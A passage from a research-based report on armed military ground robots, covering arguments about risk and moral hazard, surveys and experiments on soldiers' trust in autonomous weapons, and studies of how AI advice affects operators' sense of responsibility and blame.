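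The enemy can also shift the danger to other people and places. The Other Side of History points out that an enemy facing drones may attack the pilots, the launch sites or the communications instead. If a robot's operators work from a cellar in the next village, that village may come under fire.

### Making war easier to start

People tend to take more risks when they don't bear the consequences, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Riesen quotes the critics Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who fear that if fewer soldiers die, voters will have less reason to restrain their governments, and illegal uses of force will become more common. He replies that the same objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, including remote-controlled weapons, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons would be different.

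That is a fair reply to someone who accepts drones and rejects autonomy, but it does less to defend drones themselves. Olsthoorn notes that states have used them for targeted killings in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where sending manned aircraft was not an option. A drone may kill fewer civilians than a bomber would, but that comparison is misleading if the state would otherwise not have attacked.

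Ground robots probably create less temptation to start wars for now. Ukraine didn't choose to be invaded, and Russell observes that armies still need infantry to hold ground, so a government that starts a land war still has to risk its soldiers. But the temptation to attack may appear at lower levels of command. A company commander who wouldn't risk six men to raid an unimportant trench might send two robots, exposing anyone living nearby to an attack that otherwise wouldn't have happened. Strawser's condition about not making the world worse applies here, but a commander can't easily judge whether his army's robots will make wars more frequent, so governments have to consider that before they buy the robots.

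### Killing without risk

Many people feel that a soldier should put his own life at stake when he kills. *War without virtue?* (Sparrow, 2013) discusses a "warrior code", under which a good soldier cultivates particular virtues. One of these is physical courage, which Olsthoorn thinks unmanned weapons make largely obsolete. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, goes further and argues that riskless warfare threatens the justification for killing, even on the just side. Roughly, he thinks enemy soldiers are permitted to kill each other because each is a danger to the other.

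Strawser answers that a soldier with a just cause doesn't owe his enemy a chance to kill him. This seems right. A police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker from a distant roof takes almost no risk, and few people think he should put himself in danger first. Olsthoorn argues that restraint in using violence defines soldiers, so justice and self-control matter more than physical courage.

Distance could weaken restraint as well. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans, described a "numbed" kind of warfare in which enemies are only blips on a screen. But Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British drone crews, found that physical distance doesn't automatically cause emotional distance. He thinks the crew of a fast jet flying low over an enemy may feel more detached than a drone crew watching from far away.

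Other people's views of riskless killing also have practical effects. Olsthoorn reports that a Pakistani Taliban commander claimed each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers. The commander had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but Strawser accepts that armies shouldn't use drones if studies show that doing so makes it harder to win over local people.

The objection applies mainly to a ground robot's operator, since the squad beside the robot is still under fire. The soldiers in that squad still need courage to hold the junction and to go out if the robot breaks down.

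### Prisoners and the wounded

A robot can hold its fire when a man raises his hands, but it can't search him, tie a tourniquet round his leg or judge whether he is too frightened to follow instructions. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian robots, and some robots carry wounded men to safety, but somebody usually has to lift a badly injured man on board. Arkin's design also relies on friendly troops to collect prisoners.

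Under the law of war, an army can't ignore these tasks. The First Geneva Convention requires both sides to take all possible measures to find and collect the wounded, and Additional Protocol I forbids anyone to order that there be no survivors. Troops who can't evacuate their prisoners because of unusual combat conditions must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. Having no soldier at the junction doesn't give the commander permission to shoot.

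Defenders of Strawser's view can reply that soldiers may still follow the robot. The robot can face the three men while they might still be dangerous, and soldiers can come forward once the men have put down their weapons. If the work needs human hands from the start, the robot can't do it equally well, so there is no duty to send it alone.

Riesen also argues, for the enemy's sake, that armies should use non-lethal force whenever it achieves the goal without putting their own soldiers at unnecessary risk. Riflemen can rarely do this, but losing a robot costs only money, so a robot could get closer, wait longer or try to disable a weapon instead of killing the person holding it. A commander who sends a robot to protect his soldiers therefore loses one of the usual excuses for shooting early, unless the squad is in danger.

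## Whether soldiers are willing to fight beside an armed robot

Ordering a squad to take an armed robot to a road junction doesn't make the soldiers trust it. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn that a unit without that trust will probably ignore the robot or leave it behind, whatever the army's doctrine says. If soldiers won't work with the robot, it can't protect anyone, and the duty to send it first has little effect.

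Most soldiers in the available studies say they would work with a robot that a human controls, but far fewer accept one that decides for itself when to use force. Nearly all the respondents were answering questions about imaginary robots, and many were still officer cadets.

### What Australian cadets would accept

Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Almost all were aged 18 to 24, about a quarter were women, and 45% belonged to the Army. The survey asked whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission" and described four potentially lethal robots, each more independent than the last. The table labels each robot and shortens its description from Wyatt and Galliott (2021), *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*.

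| Robot | What it can do | How the cadets answered |
|---|---|---|
| Operated | Needs a human to control every function | About 94% at least somewhat willing, 3% at least somewhat unwilling, 3% unsure |
| Assisted | Humans control it, but it performs some preprogrammed functions alone | About 87% at least somewhat willing, 6% at least somewhat unwilling, 7% unsure |
| Preset | Makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas, without direct human oversight | 51.7% at least somewhat willing |
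| Self-directed | Sets and completes its own tasks anywhere without human input, and learns from its mistakes | 13.2% fully willing, about 47% at least somewhat unwilling |

Ukraine's Droid TW belongs in the top two rows, so nearly all these cadets would deploy with the kind of armed robot that soldiers use now. Galliott and Wyatt found it odd that anyone refused, because the Australian forces already have remote-controlled turrets and nobody seems to object to serving near them. They suspect that the word "robot" put some cadets off.

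They compare the preset robot to a semi-autonomous weapon, but it counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions because no human chooses its targets. It is close to the autonomous gun in the junction example, which the company commander confines to a stretch of road and certain hours. A slim majority of the cadets (51.7%) were therefore willing to deploy with an autonomous weapon, but only 15.8% of all cadets were fully willing. The others in that majority were "somewhat" willing. Army cadets, who are the most likely to share a position with a ground robot, were more doubtful, with 35.4% at least somewhat unwilling and 16.4% unsure.

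The share of cadets who were at least somewhat unwilling to deploy with the self-directed robot was 41.9% in the Navy, 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force, or about 47% overall when weighted by group size. Galliott and Wyatt nevertheless conclude that a "significant majority" of the cadets would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. That can be true only if cadets who were unsure count as unwilling, and while an unsure cadet might refuse, he might also just want to see the robot work first. In a note on the preset robot, Galliott and Wyatt also add the unsure Army cadets to the unwilling ones and describe them all as expressing discomfort.

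Still, an army that had to persuade nearly half its junior officers would have a serious problem. But the self-directed robot, which invents its own tasks and learns as it goes, is far more autonomous than any armed ground robot known to be in service. A cadet who refuses to work with it may not object to a gun that can only fire at armed men on a 200-metre stretch of road.

Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka apparently use the same survey in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, but they reach a more positive conclusion, that Australian cadets are open to working alongside autonomous systems under the right conditions. The figures fit this conclusion at least as well, because the cadets accepted the robots that armies have now and were divided about the ones armies might buy next.

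### Other soldiers, and civilians

In an online survey by Moshkina and Arkin that closed in October 2007, people with military experience were already more accepting of robots under a soldier's control than of autonomous ones. They made up 127 of the 430 people whose answers the survey used. Averaged across roles such as sentry duty, hostage rescue and direct combat, 87% of this group found it acceptable to use a human soldier, 79% a robot under a soldier's control and 55% an autonomous robot. Most participants volunteered after seeing the survey advertised in magazines, at talks or online, so they don't represent soldiers in general. But later studies with quite different methods found a similar drop in acceptance for autonomous weapons.

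The best designed of these is an experiment by Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023, nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a war against a near-equal enemy, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they would trust it as a partner (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*). Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the system, covering how the military used it, what it achieved and who oversaw it. This let him estimate how much each feature changed the officers' trust, which an ordinary opinion poll can't do.

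The officers trusted a system more if it did non-lethal work such as gathering intelligence, if humans supervised it and if it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out lethal strikes autonomously. They also trusted it more when its use complied with international law, even when they read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. Lushenko points out that his sample doesn't represent the American military. Senior officers are also unlikely to fight beside an armed robot themselves.

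In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same experiment to nearly 500 American cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were also more willing to work with an inaccurate one, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, which Lushenko and Sparrow published in 2024, questions the common assumption that cadets will trust AI simply because they are young. Willingness to work with an inaccurate system is worrying in future platoon leaders, because it could misidentify their own soldiers.

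Soldiers can agree to use a robot without trusting it. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because military leaders keep describing AI as essential for staying ahead of the enemy. A sergeant might likewise take the robot to a junction because his captain told him to, then place his men well away from its field of fire.

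*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of ordinary soldiers, most of them American, questioned between December 2023 and September 2024. The researchers work for the US Army's armaments centre, which develops weapons. Some soldiers answered after mock battles and others online. In the questionnaire on lethal autonomous weapons, 88 people answered in their own words. Some would never use such a weapon, others insisted that a human must pull the trigger, and a few positions allowed the AI to identify, target and attack by itself. The published summary doesn't give the share who held each view, and Mezzacappa and colleagues admit that their questions should have separated semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons more clearly.

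The Estonian evidence is closest to this report's subject because it concerns ground vehicles. Pekarev (2024), in *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, draws on interviews with 18 military personnel and focus groups with 53 citizens, all from 2021. Interviewees with hands-on experience were reportedly more hopeful about the vehicles and senior officers more sceptical, which resembles the gap between Lushenko's cadets and his senior officers. Eighteen interviews are too few to show whether experience or rank made the difference. The soldiers reportedly held the commander who gives the order responsible, and ethics wasn't one of their main worries. The citizens were uncomfortable about weaponised AI, but Pekarev found that the two groups shared a good deal of uncertainty. Both groups spoke before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made armed drones familiar to nearly everyone.

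*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger survey of public opinion, conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

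That defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper wrongly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Describing the system as defensive may have raised its ratings. People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use. Those who believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the autonomous defence system, but not of military AI in general.

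Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when respondents were told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones. Defenders of the duty to send the robot first make soldiers the same promise. Because the dispute is about whether autonomous weapons would work better, a survey that assumes they do can measure how attractive the promise is but not whether people believe it.

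### What soldiers worry about

Philosophers have written mostly about blame and dignity. The Australian cadets were more worried that the robot would shoot the wrong person. When Galliott and Wyatt asked which risks affected their willingness to deploy, the cadets gave these answers:

| Risk | Cadets who called it important |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate targeting or identification | Over 86% |
| Poor safety | 83% |
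| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Unclear accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Weaker unit cohesion | 45.4% |

Another 29.1% called accountability somewhat important, which means few cadets dismissed it. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets feared a robot going out of control more than confusion over who would be responsible for it. The cadets may also have assumed they already knew who would be responsible. An officer who expects to answer for everything his platoon does may expect to answer for its robot too.

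Between 83% and 89% of the cadets considered reducing harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians an important benefit. Fewer than 12% said the same about enemy combatants, which Galliott and Wyatt call a warning sign and a reason for more ethics training. This result offers little support for the view that a machine must not decide to kill, but a cadet could care little about reducing harm to the enemy and still think it degrading for a machine to choose whom to shoot.

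Some of the senior officers in Lushenko's study weighed lives more explicitly. One wrote that they would distrust a system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if it saved at least as many American soldiers. The legal rule of proportionality doesn't let a commander trade civilians' lives one for one for those of his own soldiers. The remark suggests that some officers will judge an armed robot mainly by whom it saves, which is also how its makers advertise it.

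Mezzacappa and colleagues found that the American soldiers had more practical concerns: battery life, bad weather, lost network connections and machines that can't adapt to unexpected events. They judged the whole weapon rather than its software alone. A robot that recognises targets very well is still no use if it gets stuck in a ditch on the way to the junction.

In the written answers, soldiers also wanted the robot to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90% of the time, and some wanted 100% accuracy for friendly troops and civilians. In two much smaller questionnaires, 22 and 10 people were asked how confident the AI would have to be before the soldier acted on its report, and the answers averaged between 70% and 80%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the 22 people were asked about several stages of an attack, and a soldier may reasonably track someone on less evidence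 than he needs to shoot. If the software's confidence estimates were accurate, a robot that fired at people it had identified with only 75% confidence would be wrong in one case out of four.

The soldiers wanted to be able to stop the weapon in an emergency and to see how it had reached its conclusions. Some said they would have to stay close to it and be extra vigilant to make sure it was working properly. This undermines one of the main reasons for sending the robot, because a soldier who has to stand nearby and watch it is exposed to the fire it was meant to spare him, and he isn't watching the road.

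When soldiers were asked what would help them decide whether to use such a weapon, they most wanted to try it themselves in difficult conditions. Their second choice was to hear from other soldiers who had used it, and they also wanted test results from people with no stake in the project. An army can provide all three, although independent testing may be the hardest to arrange because so much about these weapons is secret.

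Opinions about blame depend on who controls the robot. Among Moshkina and Arkin's respondents with military experience, 85% thought a soldier controlling a robot would be significantly responsible for its lethal mistakes, and 35% said the same of the designer. If the robot was autonomous, 72% held the designer significantly responsible and 71% blamed senior military authorities. A third blamed the robot itself. These respondents evidently believed somebody would be to blame, which is closer to the commander's view than to Sparrow's. But they were giving opinions about an imaginary case, and experiments are a better way to find out how people judge a particular death.

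### The gun or the autonomy?

A soldier who refuses to work beside an autonomous armed robot may be objecting to the autonomy, the weapon or the combination. To separate these reasons, researchers would need an experiment that changes only whether the robot is armed. An army could send squads on the same exercise with the same model of remote-controlled robot, fit half the robots with a gun that fires blanks, and measure how close the soldiers stay to the robot and how often they leave it behind. None of the studies discussed here does this, although several give partial evidence.

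Moshkina and Arkin asked one set of questions about military roles and another about situations in which the soldier or robot would take human life. Among respondents with military experience, acceptance fell between the first set and the second from 87% to 79% for human soldiers, from 79% to 70% for robots under a soldier's control and from 55% to 44% for autonomous robots. These drops of 8, 9 and 11 points are similar, so the prospect of killing seemed to bother respondents about as much when a remote-controlled robot would do it as when a soldier would. The comparison is rough because the second set also included covert operations, which people disliked for other reasons.

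The role made a bigger difference. In the same group, 85% accepted autonomous robots for reconnaissance, but only 32% accepted them for crowd control. The figures for human soldiers were 92% and 78%. Moshkina and Arkin think people object to robots that may have to use force among non-combatants. If so, soldiers might accept an armed robot in an empty field but object to the same robot near civilians.

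Lushenko's experiment and the nine-country survey both suggest that lethal use reduces support and that autonomy reduces it further. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, removing the human reduced support more when the AI's task was lethal than when it was non-lethal. But jamming enemy radios with drones and destroying enemy units differ in other ways too, so the killing may not explain the whole difference in support. A robot on a non-lethal task can also be armed, and soldiers in front of a robot that is only watching a road will still be thinking about its machine gun.

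Soldiers may distrust a weapon even when a person controls it remotely. Lushenko describes a 2017 article in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald studied the American soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. They found that these soldiers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when friendly troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. A drone has a human pilot too, so autonomy can't explain the preference. The soldiers may have felt that a pilot overhead would understand their situation better, or would care more about it. Infantry beside a remote-controlled gun could have similar doubts about an operator they have never met.

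### When cadets met an unarmed robot

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe a study that put a real robot into a military exercise. Researchers gave Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to platoons of cadets during summer training in which 357 cadets took part. About three-quarters had never used a robot in military training. The cadets could give Spot orders in ordinary speech. A researcher steered it by remote control, but it seemed to obey by itself.

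The cadets trusted each other a great deal, but they saw robots more as tools than as teammates. Many rolled their eyes when they first saw Spot. Some platoons left it behind, and others took it only as a backup.

How platoons used Spot depended on the mission. In a short raid on some buildings, many sent it ahead to look for the enemy, since it could climb stairs and enter rooms before they did. Once it walked through an area with a tripwire mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. One cadet said it was "almost like another person", but most of the cadets on the raid didn't trust Spot enough to use it until near the end.

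In a longer attack through thick woodland, by contrast, cadets soon stopped using Spot. Some had begun with high hopes, and one compared it to the Terminator, but it was slower than they were, struggled with the terrain, and gave away their position with its noise. The raid and the attack used the same robot with similar cadets, so whether soldiers trust a robot probably depends on the task and the terrain.

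Spot carried no weapon because its maker, Boston Dynamics, forbids customers to arm its products. The cadets' most common question was how much Spot could carry, because they first thought of mounting a weapon on its back. This suggests that a gun can make a robot more attractive to soldiers. But the cadets were imagining a gun pointed at the enemy, and they never had to crawl past an armed robot in the dark while someone else controlled the trigger.

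### Becoming too fond of it

Soldiers may also have the opposite problem and become so attached to a robot that they hesitate to risk it. Contact Air Land and Sea's *Study finds soldiers care about robots* describes a computer simulation by Mark Billinghurst of the University of South Australia, James Wen of the US Air Force Academy and their colleagues. Participants who worked with a robot given human-like characteristics were 12% less likely to risk its destruction than those who worked with a plain one.

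They achieved about as much overall, but only by working harder and taking more risks. That defeats the purpose of sending a robot. The duty Strawser describes, to spare soldiers unnecessary danger, and Arkin's hope that a robot can wait because nobody minds losing it both depend on soldiers treating the robot as expendable. If a squad at the junction runs out under fire to rescue the robot, the army has put them in more danger than if it had never sent one.

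The robot and the lives that participants risked were simulated, and the press account doesn't say how many people took part. A machine gun on tracks is also harder to grow attached to than a robot with a name and a personality. The American soldiers whom Mezzacappa and colleagues questioned did not regard autonomous weapons as "battle buddies" or teammates. They expected the machines to make units more lethal, improve survival and reduce workload, as they would expect of any good weapon.

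Soldiers can call a robot a tool in a questionnaire and still grow fond of it after it has saved them from a mine. The West Point cadets compared Spot to a dog while complaining about it. An army that wants soldiers to trust a robot but also to sacrifice it should probably be careful with words like "ally". It is useful for soldiers to trust a robot in the sense of knowing what its gun can hit and when it will fail, and they can do that without naming the robot.

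### Soldiers who already use them

Ukrainian soldiers already use armed robots. Makar, an officer whose company operated a Droid that helped to hold front-line positions for more than 40 days, talks about its controls, the training and the planning of missions, much as he might about any other weapon. His concerns seem closer to those of the American soldiers, who worried about batteries and mobility, than to philosophers' concerns about dignity. However, he may have focused on practical matters because the reporter asked about them.

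Makar also commands the people who control the robot, and the infantry who depend on it might describe it differently. The Droid seems to have replaced soldiers at its position instead of fighting alongside them. Troops in neighbouring positions still had to rely on it, because the enemy could have come through the gap if the gun had jammed or the link had failed. That takes a good deal of trust, but it is different from lying a few metres from the barrel and trusting the operator to know where you are.

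Ukrainian soldiers are clearly willing to depend on remote-controlled machines when the alternative is worse, since a wounded man strapped to an unarmed robot trusts its driver with his life. This doesn't mean they like the machines. A soldier who would otherwise have to hold the trench himself may welcome a robot he only half trusts, just as Lushenko's officers support systems they distrust. An Australian cadet answering a questionnaire doesn't face that pressure and can be more selective.

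The published accounts probably make the robots sound more popular than they are. They come largely from commanders and military spokespeople, who want to show that the machines work, and a unit that has abandoned its robot has little reason to show it to a journalist. None of the surveys here sampled Ukrainian troops in particular, and Jungherr and colleagues note that their nine countries don't include Ukraine.

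The Ukrainian accounts and the surveys agree where they overlap. The Australian cadets had few objections to deploying with remote-controlled robots like Ukraine's. Ukrainian experience can't yet show whether soldiers would fight beside a gun that chose its own targets. Years of working with remote-controlled robots might make them more willing, but in the podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow warns that people can get used to a technology without understanding it well. After a year beside a gun with a careful operator, a squad could be slow to notice how much has changed when software starts choosing the targets.

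## Whether people still feel and assign responsibility when a robot is involved

An operator who thinks the software made the decision may check his targets less carefully, even if the law holds him fully responsible. Other people may still blame him, or they may blame his commander, the manufacturer or the robot. Experiments suggest that people feel slightly less responsible when a machine advises them, but that onlookers hold somebody responsible about as much as when no machine is involved. None of these experiments involved an armed ground robot or real deaths.

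### How to measure a sense of agency

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing something by one's own action. People tend to answer direct questions about it in ways that flatter themselves, so many researchers measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay in milliseconds. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger. Psychologists call this effect *intentional binding* and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

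Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, report results from an earlier experiment in which people could give someone a painful electric shock. On average, participants estimated the delay between their key press and a tone at 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 when they followed orders. The difference suggests that obeying weakens the sense of agency. But the experiment measured how people perceived the timing of a tone, which is very different from whether they would accept blame for a death.

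### Soldiers under orders

Caspar's team then tested whether military life changes this effect. In the first of two experiments, 38 first-year Belgian officer cadets and 39 civilian students, all men, worked in pairs. One man faced his partner and had two keys, marked "SHOCK" and "NO SHOCK". In one condition he chose whether to shock his partner for extra money, and in the other an experimenter told him which key to press. The shocks were real, and the partners swapped roles halfway through.

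The researchers standardised each estimate by subtracting that man's average and dividing by his standard deviation. A negative score means the delay seemed shorter than usual to him, which suggests a stronger sense of agency. The civilians averaged −0.168 when they chose and 0.106 under orders. Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.61 (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). The cadets showed no significant difference, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one. It didn't matter whether an army officer in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

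The second experiment compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had become lieutenants after about five years' training. The senior cadets resembled the civilians, with −0.127 when they chose and 0.087 under orders (*d* = 0.60). The first-year cadets and privates again showed no significant difference. Scalp electrodes also recorded how strongly each man's brain responded to the tone. Under orders, the senior cadets' response was clearly stronger than the privates' (*d* = 0.77).

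Caspar and colleagues conclude that routinely following orders may weaken soldiers' sense of agency even when they are free to choose, and that officer training, which stresses accountability, may restore it. A weakened sense of agency would be worrying at the road junction, where an army might well give the stop button to a private.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but not strong. The experiments compared different men instead of following the same men through their careers, and the senior cadets had master's degrees while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. Standardising the scores also makes the groups hard to compare, because it measures each man against his own average. Men who always felt in control and men who never did could both score near zero.

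The timing measure may not track moral responsibility well either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared officer cadets with civilians and found signs of a weaker sense of agency when people disobeyed an instruction than when they obeyed it, especially among the cadets. The effect was small but odd, because someone who refuses an order to hurt another person seems to take more responsibility than someone who obeys.

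Giving an order may also weaken the feeling. In the first experiment in *Only giving orders?*, people who ordered someone else to act had a weaker sense of agency than people who acted by their own choice. The company commander and the operator at the junction could therefore each feel that the other had done it.

### Acting through a machine

Automation seems to have a similar effect. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2012 flight simulation in which people's sense of agency fell as automation increased. In another experiment, people kept their sense of control when a computer helped them point and click, but only up to a certain level of help. A robot that only alerts its operator to movement may therefore weaken his sense of agency less than one that recommends a shot.

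Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested AI advice on 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. Some cases were easy. In the morally difficult ones, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding fire could lead to the deaths of allied troops. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

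Participants rated their responsibility at 75.2 on average without AI advice and 69.1 with it. The average was also slightly lower when they had 4 seconds (70.8) than when they had 15 (73.3), and this drop was largest in the morally difficult cases. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.25 for AI advice and 0.18 for time pressure. These are large by the usual conventions because the analysis compares each participant's own ratings across conditions, which makes small but consistent changes easier to detect. AI advice lowered the average by only six points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible.

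The AI may not have changed participants' decisions. Salatino and colleagues expected people to rely on it more when they were in a hurry, but the only effect they report on attack decisions came from the type of case. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases that clearly justified it, 60% of the morally difficult ones and 2% of those where they should have held fire. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, describes similar results from experiments in which people decided whether to shoot. Software that analysed the scene made no significant difference in fairly simple situations where people trusted their own eyes.

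An operator with a poor thermal picture can't trust his own eyes as much, so he may rely more on the software. The Belgian officers also knew that nobody would die, and their training may have taught them to say that they were responsible. A human made every decision in this experiment, as with a remote-controlled or semi-autonomous robot, so the results can't show how responsible the company commander would feel for an autonomous robot that picked its own target hours after he switched it on.

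The nearest evidence on handing over the whole decision concerns money. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. Their honesty also depended on how they gave instructions. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, about half stayed honest in a group whose AI used supervised learning, in which software learns from examples, but only 12% to 16% did when they just set the AI a goal.

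*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a different money game, in which people who involved an AI gave less to the other player. Those who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because being selfish in person would have bothered them more.

A commander who tells an autonomous gun to "keep the road clear" also sets a goal and leaves the unpleasant details to a machine. Cheating for a few dollars is very different from killing, and an officer who expects an inquiry has more reason to be careful than an anonymous volunteer. Still, these results give armies a reason to make commanders state exactly what the gun may shoot at, where and for how long.

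### Moral advice from a robot

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer working relationship. For three months, 62 American military cadets took a course in which an adviser helped them gather intelligence, check targets and assess threats in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human doing the same job for the other 21.

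The cadets then had to divide the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). Each cadet first chose alone. The adviser then recommended in writing the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians. After the cadet had answered again, the adviser recommended sacrificing the soldiers instead, to keep civilian deaths as low as possible.

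The robot and the human had almost the same influence. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 with a human (48%). After the second, 18 of those 20 and all 10 of those with a human changed it again. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer, and nearly all the rest ended with one that protected civilians more.

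Yet several cadets denied that the robot had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called it a program that saw only the end goal and knew nothing of moral correctness. Some thought it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Among cadets with a human adviser, one called him an idiot, but none doubted that he could reason morally. Tossell and colleagues don't report how many cadets rejected the robot's morals.

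Cadets distrusted the robot's morals but followed its advice as often as a human's. They may have responded to the argument rather than the adviser, since the first recommendation drew attention to the lower death toll. A printed note might have had the same effect, and the study can't rule this out because it had no group without an adviser. No more than 8% of the explanations at either stage said the cadet was just following the adviser.

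The study didn't ask the cadets how responsible they felt, but their explanations suggest that most saw the choice as their own. This is partly reassuring, though it also means that an operator could sincerely tell an inquiry that he had made up his own mind when the software had swayed him. The first recommendation moved nearly half the cadets towards sacrificing civilians to save soldiers. If sacrificing civilians means attacking them deliberately, the law of war forbids it however many lives it saves.

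### The retribution gap

People outside the chain of command may have a simpler reaction to a wrongful killing: they want someone to pay for it. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots will sometimes make this impossible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. In some cases nobody, human or robot, deserves the blame for harm that a robot does. This is the responsibility gap.
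2. People nevertheless want to hold somebody responsible for serious harm and to punish them.
3. In those cases people will want to punish someone, but there will be nobody who deserves it. Danaher calls this the *retribution gap*.

He fears that people will then look for a scapegoat, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. They might also blame the robot and excuse a careless human, and a manufacturer could encourage this. If courts often refuse to punish anyone, people may lose trust in the law.

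Kneer and Christen tested part of this argument online with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read a story adapted from Sparrow's, in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. About half read that the pilot was a human called Woods, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7.

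| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the robot pilot was than the human pilot (*d*) | How much more responsible the general was if he sent the robot (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

People thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. They held the general more responsible when the robot flew the aircraft, and the average rating for the pilot (human or robot) and general combined did not differ significantly between the versions.

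Participants blamed the general more for sending the robot, which contradicts a statement in the paper that people partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system. However, participants held the general less responsible than a human pilot who had dropped the bomb himself. When a robot is used, there may therefore be no human whom people blame as much as they would have blamed that pilot.

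These answers are consistent with the view that the commander is responsible for the robot, but they can't show that blaming him is fair. They are evidence against Sparrow's prediction that people would be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may wrongly attribute intentions to such systems. A story about an AI that makes "its own decisions" tends to encourage this mistake, but a description of a machine gun on tracks might not.

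The test also leaves out two important parts of Danaher's worry. Participants were asked who was responsible, but not whom they wanted to punish. Kneer and Christen mention a 2022 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to humans, so the general might get more blame but less punishment. Participants also couldn't blame the manufacturer. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, most respondents with military experience blamed an autonomous robot's designer, so including the manufacturer might have reduced the general's share of the blame.

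### Blame inside the team

People may judge a robot differently when they work with it in a team than when they read about it in a story. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 volunteers guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simple computer game. An AI teammate gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. The teammate had a human-like or machine-like picture and a rank of one, two or three stars, while the volunteers always had two. After each round, the volunteers rated how much their teammate was to blame for any errors on a scale from 1 to 7.

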